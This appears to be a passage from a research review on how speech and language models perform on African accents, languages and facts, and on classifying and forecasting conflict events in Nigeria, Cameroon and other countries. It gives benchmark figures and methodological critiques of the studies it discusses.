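These errors also affect people who speak English with an African accent. Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 2.0% on LibriSpeech, a set of English audiobook recordings, but 26.5% on AfriSpeech-200, a collection of African-accented English, and 19.3% on 42 hours of parliamentary proceedings from Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Gemini's rates were similar, while GPT-4o's were 5.3%, 36.5% and 41.9% on the same three datasets. This gap falls outside the language and regional gaps defined earlier, because the language stays the same and the topic need not be African.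 It would affect a Kenyan nurse dictating a note in English about any patient.

Accent does not explain all of the increase. The parliamentary recordings have background noise and people talking over one another, and AfriSpeech-200 includes clinical speech. Whisper did worse on AfriSpeech-200 than on the noisier parliamentary recordings, so medical vocabulary may hinder it as much as noise does. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) combines seven collections of African-accented English so that users can compare systems separately on medical, legal or conversational speech.

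Whisper's error rates were only 10% to 13% on two older public collections of African-accented English. Awobade and colleagues suspect that systems' training data included those recordings, so the newer collections are a better guide to performance.

### Unscripted speech

Most of the African-language recordings in AfriVox are of people reading aloud. A follow-up, *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026), tested newer systems on spontaneous speech from podcasts, interviews and conversations. Across 14 languages, the error rate averaged 23.8% for Sahara-v2, 32.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 32.2% for the largest Omnilingual model.

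The averages cover a wide range of results. Gemini 3 Flash's error rate was 7.6% in Swahili, which is good enough for many uses, and 72.9% in Fulani. The Fulani figure comes from 46 sentences, but the AfriVox result for Fulani was also poor. In Swahili and Kinyarwanda, most systems did better on spontaneous speech than on read speech, possibly because they had trained on similar recordings.

Names and numbers matter most when a caller names a village or states a dose. Sahara-v2's error rate was 20.3% in sentences containing a number and 23.1% in sentences containing a name, compared with 16.1% in general speech. These rates count errors in every word of the sentence, so they do not show how often the name or number itself was wrong.

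The choice of recordings may also have helped Sahara-v2. To clean two of the collections, the team listened to recordings on which its best model did unusually badly and removed the faulty ones. Faulty recordings that caused errors only in other systems would have remained. The low error rates in some languages are still encouraging, and further training on a few hundred hours of speech can reduce errors considerably.

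### Questions about African cultures

*Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can both hear and answer questions about local life. Native speakers in 12 countries wrote roughly 7,500 questions and answers based on pictures, in 15 African languages and in English, and then recorded the questions. One picture shows a rack of snacks, and the question is which Ugandan company makes them.

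*Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, the university that led the work, describes a slightly larger version of the benchmark, with 16 languages. In the article, co-author Thamar Solorio appears to call the same benchmark AfriCVQA.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the seven models. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a commercial model, and the other two are small open-weight models. In the multiple-choice tests, the prompt named the country and gave four options, so guessing would score 25%. In the open-ended tests, the model had to produce the answer itself, without being told the country.

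| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro: English | African | Gemma 3n 4B: English | African | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B: English | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written, multiple choice | 78.7 | 76.3 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 50.7 | 31.0 |
| Spoken, multiple choice | 81.6 | 73.4 | 38.6 | 29.0 | 48.7 | 29.5 |
| Written, open-ended | 37.6 | 37.1 | 19.3 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 2.6 |
| Spoken, open-ended | 43.9 | 32.1 | 15.6 | 4.6 | 15.3 | 3.3 |

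On written multiple-choice questions, Gemini lost only 2.4 points when the language changed from English to an African one, while the open-weight models lost between 11 and 20. In the African languages, Gemini scored almost 33 points higher than the best open-weight model, Gemma 3 27B.

Naming the country in the prompt seems to double Gemini's score on spoken open-ended questions in African languages, from 32.1% to 66.1%. The higher figure is hard to believe, because the model scored 38.4% on the same questions in written form with the country named.

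### Failure to hear, to understand and to know

Tonja and colleagues ran simpler tests to find out why models failed. To test speech processing, they asked each model to name the language of a recording and to transcribe it. Gemini identified the language 96% of the time, but the two Qwen models did so 2% and 4% of the time, below the 7% expected from guessing among 15 languages. The open-weight models' word error rates in transcription ranged from 85% to over 100%. Because these models could not process the speech in spoken open-ended questions, their near-zero scores on those questions are weak evidence about their knowledge.

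To test understanding separately from hearing, the team used written sentence pairs from IrokoBench, which require almost no local knowledge. Gemini's score fell from 89.7% in English to 76.3% in the African languages. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B's fell from 81.1% to 34.3%, about what guessing among three answers would give, so it understood almost none of the text in the African languages.

Asking the questions in English removes the African language as a source of error, so most of the remaining errors must come from missing knowledge or from failing to recognise the picture. Gemini still got 21% of the multiple-choice questions and over 60% of the open-ended ones wrong.

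Tonja and colleagues conclude that weak language understanding is the main limitation, because changing the language lowered scores more on the control tests than on the cultural questions. This comparison doesn't quite support their conclusion, because it shows that language matters less for the cultural questions but doesn't measure how much knowledge is missing. Gemini lost 21 points in English, far more than the 2.4 it lost when the language changed. The small open-weight models have severe problems with both language and knowledge.

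The benchmark also has no matching questions about Europe or America. Its English scores show that models lack some knowledge of African cultures, but not whether they know less about these cultures than about others.

### Facts about countries, asked in English

Asking the same factual question about several countries in one language measures a regional gap. WorldBench did this in 2024 with World Bank statistics and found large differences in accuracy between parts of the world. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) also varied the language. It tested eight models on 100 questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, mostly on population and health statistics such as the total fertility rate. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

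| Language of the question | About the US | About the UK | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2 | 49.2 | 20.1 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 44.2 | 44.9 | 17.5 |
| Hausa | 35.1 | 35.2 | 15.1 |
| Igbo | 33.5 | 34.2 | 13.2 |
| Yoruba | 26.6 | 27.5 | 11.2 |

In English, scores are about 30 points lower on Nigeria than on the UK and the US, and the gap is wider for the strongest models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 scored 28% or 29% on Nigeria but between 66% and 79% on the other two countries.

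The models score 9 points lower in Yoruba than in English on questions about Nigeria, and over 20 points lower on questions about the other countries. In both cases, the drop is a little under half of their English score.

Afolabi and colleagues also asked the Nigerian questions in the four Nigerian languages but requested answers in English. Scores barely changed, so trouble writing answers in those languages does not explain the models' failures. The models may still have misunderstood the questions, and the higher score for questions in English suggests that they did so fairly often.

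The size of the regional gap is less certain than its existence. Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 come from a single 2024 survey, while the British and American answers come from a wider range of sources. Some models may have finished training before the Nigerian survey's report had spread online. Afolabi and colleagues reject this explanation for the gap because the models did no better on questions from the 2006 census, but there are only three such questions.

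The researchers then tested Claude Opus 5 in English on about 120 questions for each of the 54 African countries. It correctly answered 98% of the questions on politics and 96% of those on culture, but only 26% of those on statistics. The model could therefore correctly name a country's president but give an agency a badly wrong figure for child mortality.

Overall scores ranged from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco. Libya, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were all near 31%, while Kenya scored 51.2% and Uganda 54.0%. With so few questions per country, small differences may be due to chance. Cameroon's 42.4% and Nigeria's 36.0%, for example, are too close to show that the model is more accurate about Cameroon.

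Local exams provide evidence on a wider range of subjects. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, collected over 220,000 multiple-choice questions from 86 countries, mostly from school, university and professional exams, and added English translations. The questions cover 91 languages, 32 of them African. On 13.6% of the questions about a particular region, 23 models together did no better than guessing, both in the original language and in English. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of such questions. A wrong answer key would produce the same pattern, although native speakers checked that the questions had been copied correctly.

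Other quizzes give mixed results. In *ListQA* (2026), which draws on Wikipedia, models of every family and size did worst on content about Africa and Asia. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), however, the model Velvet-14B answered 66% of questions about Africa correctly and 59% of those about Europe. Trivia writers may choose better-known facts when they write about Africa. The regional gap depends partly on which facts a test includes. It is best documented for official statistics.

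### Quiz questions and practical advice

Low quiz scores help show where a model is unreliable. If a model cannot give a country's vaccination rate from memory, nobody should rely on it for that figure unless it can consult a source. High scores are weaker evidence that a model will be reliable in use, especially when the test is multiple-choice. Gemini's score on the cultural questions fell by about half without the four answer options, and people calling for help will ask questions without such options.

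Practical questions also differ from quiz questions. The answer to "Where can I take my daughter tonight?" changes when a clinic closes or a road floods, so no model can have learned it in training. A good reply might need to ask where the caller is or how ill the child is, and none of these tests measures whether a model does so.

These tests also give no credit for caution. NaijaFacts marks both a refusal and an invented number as wrong, although a caller is much safer hearing "I don't know" than a false clinic address. Its scores therefore measure how often models are right, but not how often they would mislead someone.

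An organisation can give a model its own up-to-date list of clinics, so that the model relies far less on what it learned in training. Afolabi and colleagues likewise expect that access to official tables would help models more than further general training. But if the system misrecognises the spoken name of a caller's village, it would still send the caller to the wrong clinic, however accurate the list.

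## An experiment on conflict reports from Nigeria and Cameroon

Muki and Owolabi had six models classify 1,000 ACLED events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon. All six were more accurate on Nigeria, three of them by nearly 10 percentage points. The gap appeared even though classifying conflict reports should depend less on what a model has learned about a country than answering questions about child mortality or vaccination rates does, because the facts are in the text. Part of the gap probably comes from the kinds of event in each test set. But the four general models also misclassified battles as attacks on civilians more often for Cameroon, which the mix of events does not explain.

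### The reports, the categories and the models

Each model used the short note accompanying an event to classify it as one of ACLED's six event types. One Cameroonian note, for example, describes about a hundred residents of Djoum demonstrating because the government had not compensated them for the houses it had destroyed, so the correct type is "protests".

Much of the experiment concerns the distinction between battles and violence against civilians. ACLED defines a battle as a violent interaction between two organised armed groups, and violence against civilians as violence by an organised armed group against unarmed non-combatants. If soldiers kill a rebel in a firefight, the event is a battle, but if they capture and disarm him before killing him, it is violence against civilians. ACLED classes looting without other violence separately, as a strategic development.

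The notes are in English even for places in French-speaking Cameroon, such as Djoum, so the experiment measures a regional gap. French could still affect the results indirectly, because ACLED's researchers use sources in over 75 languages and translate what they take from French ones.

The four general models, all open-weight, are Gemma 3 4B from Google, Llama 3.2 3B from Meta, Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral AI and OLMo 2 7B from the Allen Institute for AI. They have three to seven billion parameters, few enough to run on a good laptop. The other two, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, are domain-adapted models trained further on ACLED data. AfroConfliBERT can only choose a category, while AfroConfliLLAMA writes its answers as the general models do.

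In the main test, the prompt named the six categories but included neither ACLED's definitions nor any worked examples. It therefore gave the general models no guidance on the conventions that the adapted models had been trained on. An organisation that put the definitions in its prompt might get better results from the same models.

### Accuracy in the two countries

The table shows, in percent, accuracy and macro recall, which gives all six categories equal weight.

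| Model | Accuracy: Cameroon | Nigeria | Gap | Macro recall: Cameroon | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 69.9 | 79.3 | 9.4 | 75.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.8 | 78.5 | 9.7 | 65.4 | 67.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 66.2 | 76.0 | 9.8 | 67.1 | 58.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.8 | 65.4 | 3.6 | 67.2 | 59.1 |
| AfroConfliBERT | 94.3 | 97.2 | 2.9 | 94.2 | 97.8 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 96.4 | 97.0 | 0.6 | 96.0 | 98.3 |

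With 1,000 reports per country, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 4 points for a general model, so Gemma's gap is weak evidence on its own. AfroConfliLLAMA's gap is also too small to distinguish from chance. AfroConfliBERT's gap is more reliable, and although it looks small, the model made about twice as many errors on the Cameroon reports (57) as on the Nigeria reports (28).

In Cameroon, the general models often labelled strategic developments as violence against civilians. All four gave that label to a report of militants looting two houses in Waza, which both adapted models classified correctly. This mistake is easy to make without knowing ACLED's rules. ACLED also warns that its data on strategic developments are less comparable than its data on violence and demonstrations, because what counts as important depends on the country. The category may therefore contain different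 kinds of event in Cameroon and Nigeria.

### How much of the gap is event mix?

Mistral, OLMo and Gemma have lower accuracy in Cameroon than in Nigeria but higher macro recall. This can happen when a model's weakest categories are more common in one country. Suppose a model recognises 90% of battles and 40% of strategic developments in country A, and 95% and 50% in country B. If battles make up 80% of the test set in A and 40% in B, its accuracy is 80% in A and 68% in B, even though it is better at both categories in B.

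Mistral's results fit this pattern. Its accuracy is below its macro recall in Cameroon and above it in Nigeria, so its errors fall more on common categories in Cameroon and on rare ones in Nigeria. Macro recall is an imperfect correction, because recall for a rare category may be based on only a few events. Still, if these three models were simply worse at interpreting Cameroonian reports, their macro recall should have been lower there too.

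Battles and attacks on civilians together make up 701 of the Cameroonian events and 682 of the Nigerian ones, so any large difference in the mix of event types must be in the split between these two categories or among the other four. A direct check would apply each model's recall for each event type in the two countries to the same mix of events. The numbers needed are in the study's confusion matrices, which show how many events of each type received each label.

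Precision, unlike recall, changes with the mix of events even when the model's behaviour stays the same. OLMo's F1 for protests was 0.72 in Nigeria and 0.19 in Cameroon. Muki and Owolabi report that models found nearly all the protests in both countries. If OLMo did so in Cameroon, an F1 of 0.19 means that only about one in nine of the events it labelled as protests was a protest. For instance, it labelled three kidnappings by separatists as protests. Where real protests are rare, even a modest number of such errors lowers F1 sharply.

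Differences in the mix of events can also distort comparisons between languages. In *LEMONADE*, Semnani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models sort the news articles behind ACLED events into 25 narrower types. The table gives results for five of the 20 languages. The first column of figures shows the score for always choosing the most common type in that language.

| Language | Commonest type | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 8B, trained on the task |
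|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31.0 | 55.0 | 72.2 | 80.4 |
| French | 29.8 | 51.8 | 73.0 | 79.6 |
| Arabic | 15.8 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 82.6 |
| Somali | 49.4 | 24.0 | 80.4 | 70.9 |
| Korean | 98.8 | 51.2 | 85.6 | 99.6 |

GPT-4o scored 85.6 in Korean, but answering "peaceful protest" every time would score 98.8. Its score was 8 points higher in Somali than in English, but this does not show that it reads Somali better, because one event type accounts for almost half of the Somali articles. Llama 3.1 8B scored far lower in Somali than it would have by always choosing the most common type. These comparisons also mix the language gap with the regional gap, since the Somali articles are mostly about different places from the English ones.

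### Other differences between the countries

Muki and Owolabi also replaced place names with "Location X" in some reports. If the names themselves were affecting the models' answers, many answers should have changed. Across the six models, only 9 of 204 answers changed for Cameroon (4.4%) and 5 of 204 for Nigeria (2.5%). Trivial edits, such as changing Monday to Tuesday, changed 12.2% of answers for Cameroon and 4.4% for Nigeria. Other clues, such as the name of an armed group, could still have revealed the country, but this result is evidence against the idea that an unfamiliar place name is enough to cause errors.

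ACLED warns that the wording and detail of the notes also vary between regions and researchers, which makes regions hard to compare. In this test, 25% of the Nigerian notes were long or very long, compared with 14% of the Cameroonian ones. But length was almost uncorrelated with errors in either country, so shorter notes do not explain the gap.

The sources also differ, and they can change suddenly. According to its *Data Update* (2025), ACLED lost a key data-sharing partner in December 2024, and the number of events it recorded in Cameroon fell sharply, especially in the Northwest and Southwest. It later added over 2,300 events from a local network. The loss probably did not affect the experiment, because the Cameroonian events that Muki and Owolabi list date from 2020 to mid-2024. But a model tested on those events may now be given notes based on different sources.

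### Battles mistaken for attacks on civilians

Muki and Owolabi give names to two errors. False legitimation is labelling violence against civilians as a battle. False illegitimation is labelling a battle as violence against civilians. The names refer to the law of war, which permits attacks on fighters and prohibits attacks on civilians. The rates are:

False legitimation rate = attacks on civilians labelled as battles / all attacks on civilians

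False illegitimation rate = battles labelled as attacks on civilians / all battles

The Cameroonian test set has 339 battles and 362 attacks on civilians. Gemma labelled 62 of the battles as attacks on civilians, a false illegitimation rate of 18.3%. It labelled none of the attacks on civilians as battles, so its false legitimation rate was zero. An analyst who relied on Gemma's labels would add 62 false attacks to the 362 real ones, and could overestimate how often armed groups targeted civilians.

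| Model | False illegitimation, %: Cameroon | Nigeria | False legitimation, %: Cameroon | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.3 | 11.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.3 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| AfroConfliBERT | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

These rates are better evidence of a regional gap than overall accuracy is, because each is a share of one type of event and does not depend on how common that type is in the test set. All four general models mislabelled a larger share of battles in Cameroon than in Nigeria, and each difference was larger than chance would usually produce. The battles in the two countries may still differ in kind. For example, reports of fighting with separatists in villages could more closely resemble reports of attacks on villagers.

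A model with a false legitimation rate of zero can still misclassify attacks on civilians, because the rate counts only attacks labelled as battles and the model can choose from four other wrong categories. During local elections in Gwanki, Nigeria, a soldier fired at a crowd and killed a girl. Llama classified this as a protest, which hides the soldier's attack just as calling it a battle would, but the rate does not include this error.

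The labels also don't support the rates' legal names, because ACLED's categories describe who used force against whom, not whether it was lawful. An unlawful act can occur within a battle, and an event is still classed as a battle when civilians are caught in the crossfire. A drone strike on a market falls under explosions and remote violence, so neither rate includes it.

### Adding worked examples to the prompt

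Developers often try to correct a model by putting labelled examples in the prompt, a method called few-shot prompting. Muki and Owolabi tried three and then five examples of each category. The table shows the effect in Cameroon. In each pair, the first number is battles labelled as attacks on civilians and the second is attacks on civilians labelled as battles.

| Model | No examples | Three per category | Five per category |
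|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62 and 0 | 22 and 9 | 34 and 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35 and 0 | 19 and 15 | 12 and 13 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 and 6 | 32 and 1 | 36 and 1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 14 and 6 | 11 and 6 | 38 and 3 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 1 and 3 | 3 and 7 | 4 and 6 |

The examples helped Gemma and made Mistral worse. OLMo improved slightly with three examples but made more than twice as many errors with five. Muki and Owolabi describe Llama as nearly neutral with five examples because its two error rates are almost equal, but a model with balanced errors can still be inaccurate. With three examples, Llama made 34 errors of these two kinds instead of 35, but 15 of them were missed attacks on civilians, up from none. An organisation that mainly fears missing such attacks would be worse off.

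The choice of examples may be part of the problem. Muki and Owolabi picked clear cases that models had already classified correctly, and these do little to show how to distinguish a battle from an attack on civilians when a report is ambiguous.

### State forces and other armed groups

Muki and Owolabi also checked whether models treated state forces, such as soldiers and police, differently from other armed groups. One of their measures, statistical parity difference, is the share of state-force events that a model labels as violence against civilians minus the share for other groups. In Nigeria, it ranged from −18 points for Gemma to −36 for Llama. It was −31 for AfroConfliBERT, and Muki and Owolabi conclude that even the adapted models are biased in favour of the state.

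That conclusion does not follow, because the measure does not account for how often each group actually attacked civilians. Suppose state forces attacked civilians in 15 of 100 events and other armed groups did so in 45 of 100. A classifier that made no errors would still have a difference of −30 points. AfroConfliBERT's accuracy in Nigeria is 97.2%, so most of its difference must already be present in ACLED's labels. Muki and Owolabi write that the comparison involves identical tactical contexts, but the measure does not match events by context.

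The other measures compare the labels with the right answers and are more informative. In Nigeria, Mistral correctly identified attacks on civilians 22.5 percentage points less often when state forces were responsible, and OLMo 12.5 points less often. For AfroConfliBERT, the difference was 4 points, which could be due to chance. Llama had no such shortfall, but it wrongly labelled other events as attacks on civilians 17.7 points more often when a non-state group was involved.

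The pattern differed in Cameroon, where OLMo was better at recognising attacks by state forces than attacks by other groups, and AfroConfliBERT was more likely to accuse state forces falsely. The evidence therefore supports a concern about particular models in particular countries, but it does not show that every model favours the state.

### Changes of wording

A model should give the same label to two reports of the same event, even if one writer was angrier than the other. To test this, Muki and Owolabi made small changes to reports and counted how often the label changed, which they call the flip rate. They added condemning words such as "unprovoked", attributed the report to state media, or replaced "attacked" with another verb. For comparison, they made neutral edits, such as changing "two" to "three".

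The study's most striking figure is a flip rate of 66.7% in Cameroon after adding "violating human rights", but this means only that four of six answers changed. The study tested six models, and the number of answers behind each flip rate is a multiple of six, so these six answers almost certainly come from showing one report to each model once. With so few answers, the true rate could be anywhere from 22% to 96%.

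Muki and Owolabi compare this figure with 34.2% for Nigeria, but the Nigerian figure is a different measure, OLMo's flip rate for all condemning phrases. OLMo's equivalent rate in Cameroon is 37.5%, almost the same. The table compares condemning phrases with neutral edits for every model, in percent.

| Model | Cameroon: condemning | Neutral | Nigeria: condemning | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
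| OLMo 2 7B | 37.5 | 13.3 | 34.2 | 5.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.5 | 13.3 | 26.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.5 | 26.7 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.0 | 6.7 | 18.4 | 5.3 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 5.0 | 13.3 | 10.5 | 5.3 |
| AfroConfliBERT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |

Only Mistral and OLMo, on the Nigerian reports, differ from their rates for neutral edits by more than chance would explain. The Nigerian evidence is stronger when all models are combined. Adding "unprovoked" changed 21.1% of 114 answers and "using excessive force" changed 19.3%, compared with 4.4% for neutral edits.

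The same two phrases had similar effects in Cameroon, where they changed 16.7% and 14.9% of answers. The main difference is that neutral edits changed more answers there, 12.2%, which made any additional effect from the phrases harder to detect. Muki and Owolabi instead conclude that models respond to wording differently in the two countries, because only the Nigerian results are statistically significant.

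These rates probably overstate how often wording would matter in ordinary use. They come from about 20 reports per country, apparently ones on which the models already disagreed. Some edits also add information. A reader told that an attack was unprovoked might reasonably doubt that it was a battle between two sides. The test does show that Mistral and OLMo can change their labels when a writer adds a judgement to an otherwise identical report, a weakness that a party to the conflict could exploit.

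### Explanations that leave out the cause

When the label changed, Muki and Owolabi asked the model to explain its answer before and after the edit, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned the inserted words. For the 178 labels that changed across the four general models in Cameroon, only 22 explanations (12%) mentioned them. Llama gave a different explanation in 98% of cases but mentioned the inserted words in 18%.

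Muki and Owolabi overstate this finding when they call it a definitive sign of bias in the models. The prompt limited each explanation to three points of at most 20 words, so a model could have left out a phrase for lack of space. The finding still matters to an analyst who hopes to catch errors by reading explanations, because most explanations would look plausible without revealing what had changed the answer.

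AfroConfliBERT cannot write explanations, so the team used a method that estimates how much each token contributed to the label. The most important token was a verb such as "killed" or "ambushed" in 12 of 20 reports, and a punctuation mark in the other eight. Part of AfroConfliBERT's accuracy may therefore come from the format of ACLED notes, and it could do worse on text messages or field reports without that format.

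### What a confidence threshold would achieve

The models also gave a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. A confidence threshold for automatic decisions works only if high-confidence answers are likely to be right, but the general models were usually overconfident. For Cameroon, Llama's answers were right about 15% of the time at any stated confidence below 0.8.

Muki and Owolabi tried two ways of correcting confidence scores. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's scores by a single number, made almost no difference. Isotonic regression uses labelled reports, for which the right answers are known, to estimate how often the model is right at each level of confidence, and replaces its scores with those rates. This reduced the error in the confidence scores by 28% in Cameroon and 17% in Nigeria. To use isotonic regression, an organisation would need labelled reports from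 the country where it works.

The table shows what the results at a threshold of 0.9 would mean for 1,000 reports from each country. The last two columns are calculated from the study's figures.

| Model and country | Automated share | Accuracy on those reports | Errors that pass | Reports left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Nigeria | 84% | 88.8% | 94 | 160 |
| Llama, Cameroon | 64% | 69.0% | 198 | 360 |
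| Mistral, Nigeria | 56% | 94.6% | 30 | 440 |
| Mistral, Cameroon | 53% | 81.1% | 100 | 470 |
| OLMo, Nigeria | 51% | 89.2% | 55 | 490 |
| OLMo, Cameroon | 45% | 77.7% | 100 | 550 |
| Gemma, Nigeria | 39% | 93.5% | 25 | 610 |
| Gemma, Cameroon | 28% | 80.3% | 55 | 720 |

Muki and Owolabi highlight Llama in Nigeria and Mistral in Cameroon. Llama would decide 840 of the Nigerian reports and get 94 of those wrong. Mistral would decide 530 of the Cameroonian reports and get 100 of those wrong. The number of errors is about the same, but people would have to read nearly three times as many Cameroonian reports as Nigerian ones.

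This comparison changes both the model and the country. With Mistral in both countries, the human workload is almost equal, at 440 and 470 reports, but errors more than triple in Cameroon. Llama would leave more than twice as many reports to people in Cameroon and still make about twice as many errors. Its threshold raises accuracy there only from 66.5% to 69.0%.

The thresholds were probably tested on far fewer reports than the main results. Without a threshold, Llama's accuracy in Nigeria is 86.5% in this test but 78.5% in the main one, and the published figures are consistent with a sample of 200 reports per country. If the sample was that size, Mistral's 81.1% accuracy in Cameroon comes from 106 reports. Its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 87%, so an organisation that needed at least 80% could not be confident of getting it.

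Muki and Owolabi also write that even the strongest models need people to review about 47% of Cameroonian reports to keep accuracy above 80%. That applies only to the general models, since AfroConfliBERT was right on 94.3% of all the Cameroonian reports with no threshold.

### Would the adapted models do as well on new events?

The adapted models' scores are a fair measure of performance only if their training data left out the 2,000 test events. A model could reach 97% either by learning to interpret the notes or by having seen many of them before, and the score alone does not show which. Muki and Owolabi call the main test "zero-shot", meaning that the prompt contained no examples, but both adapted models had already trained on ACLED data. An organisation should ask which events that training included before it relies on these scores.

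Removing the test events from the training data might not be enough. Muki and Owolabi list events from March 2020 to September 2024, and reports of the same fighting in the same months often share names and phrases. Semnani and colleagues reduced this problem by training models on events from January to March 2024 and testing them on events from the following ten months. The training data did not include 44% of the groups and other participants in the later events.

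This made a large difference in one *LEMONADE* task, in which models matched the participants in an article to a list of known groups. The highest-scoring trained model, Aya Expanse 8B, scored 84.5 for participants that appeared in its training data and 12.6 for new ones. Choosing an event type depends less on names, so AfroConfliBERT should lose less accuracy when a new armed group appears, but only a test on later events would show how much.

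All four general models are small, so their results may understate what current models can do. In *LEMONADE*, GPT-4o averaged 79.6 without training on the task, compared with 59.5 for Llama 3.1 8B, and today's commercial models are stronger than GPT-4o. But Aya Expanse, which is no larger than Llama, reached 87.5 after training on the task. Those tests used original news articles, which are longer and less uniform than ACLED's notes.

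Adapting a model doesn't always take much data. In the full *LEMONADE* task, which also requires details such as the place and the participants, Aya Expanse scored 57.9 after training on 214 examples, compared with 58.3 for the best system built on GPT-4o. ACLED considers models without task training "often too inaccurate" for its data, and it trained a small classifier on no more than 100 examples per category to pick out events on a given theme from its notes.

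## Experiments on forecasting conflict in countries with little news coverage

Unlike a model that sorts reports of conflict, one that forecasts conflict may have to rely on what it learned in training. Nemkova tested two models this way on 22 countries, nine of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Over 30 months in those nine countries, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that violence would escalate in 265 of 270 cases, but violence escalated in only 75. Nemkova concludes that language models categorise conflicts instead of forecasting them, and attributes this to uneven news coverage. But the test gave the models little chance to forecast, and their answers do not follow news coverage closely.

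### The media attention ratio

Nemkova measured coverage with a media attention ratio:

Media attention ratio = average English-language news articles per month / average ACLED events per month

The article counts come from GDELT, a database that indexes news from thousands of outlets. Nemkova kept articles on conflict and protest published between January 2020 and February 2026, and counted each web address once. A country with 300 articles and 150 events in an average month has a ratio of 2.

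The ratio ranges from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. Nemkova treats a ratio of up to 2 as little coverage and one above 10 as heavy coverage. Burkina Faso, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), Somalia and South Sudan have little coverage, as do Myanmar and Yemen. Ethiopia, Mali, Nigeria and Sudan are in the middle group. Only Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland have heavy coverage.

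This ratio is a rough guide to what a model could have learned about a country. Ukraine had 1.1 million articles, more than any other country, but falls in the middle group because it also had the most events. The ratio leaves out reporting in French, which models also train on, and this matters for Burkina Faso, Mali and the DRC.

### The test and the scores

The test set covers the last 30 months for each country, which makes 660 cases. Violence escalated in 132 of them, meaning deaths exceeded 130% of their recent level. The first prompt gave only the country's name and the dates. A second prompt also gave the number of ACLED events in each of three earlier months.

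Nemkova compared the models with three simple methods. The first always predicts escalation. The second, a persistence rule, predicts escalation if deaths in the past two weeks were more than 1.3 times those in the two weeks before. The third is a logistic regression, a statistical method that combines several numbers into a probability. Its eleven inputs cover the 30 days before the forecast period and include total deaths, deaths per event and whether violence was rising. The country's name is not an input.

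The table shows F1 for each group of countries. The overall figure for the persistence rule is calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Little coverage | Middle group | Heavy coverage | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict escalation | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Persistence rule | 0.362 | 0.273 | 0.231 | 0.306 |
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama, name and dates | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
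| GPT-4o, name and dates | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Llama, with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o, with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

The regression has the highest overall score, but its lead over Llama without event counts is small for a test with 132 escalations, and Nemkova gives no margin of error. The scores in the heavy-coverage column are weak evidence because those four countries had only five escalations in total.

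### How a constant answer scores 0.403

Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with little coverage. Violence escalated in 53 of them, so its precision was 53/210, or 0.252. It missed no escalation, so its recall was 1:

F1 = 2 × 0.252 × 1 / (0.252 + 1) = 0.403

The other 157 predictions were false alarms. They lowered Llama's precision, but F1 does not count correctly predicted quiet months, so never predicting one did not lower its score any further. An agency could not use these forecasts to decide when to move staff, because they were the same every month.

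The F1 score of a method that always predicts escalation depends only on how often violence escalates. If the share of escalations is *b*, F1 is 2*b*/(1 + *b*), which is 0.40 when a quarter of cases are escalations and 0.08 when 4% are. F1 can therefore differ between groups of countries even if a model is equally unskilled in all of them, much as the mix of events can distort comparisons of accuracy.

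### Does coverage explain the answers?

The next table shows how many of the 30 months each model flagged as escalations in the nine sub-Saharan countries. The counts are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Country | Coverage | Actual escalations | Flagged by Llama | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by Llama with event counts | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | Little | 10 | 30 | 30 | 14 | 7 |
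| Central African Republic | Little | 9 | 30 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| DRC | Little | 7 | 30 | 29 | 8 | 0 |
| Somalia | Little | 7 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| South Sudan | Little | 9 | 30 | 24 | 8 | 2 |
| Ethiopia | Middle | 11 | 26 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Mali | Middle | 9 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 1 |
| Nigeria | Middle | 7 | 29 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Sudan | Middle | 6 | 30 | 30 | 9 | 2 |
| Total | | 75 | 265 | 168 | 92 | 26 |

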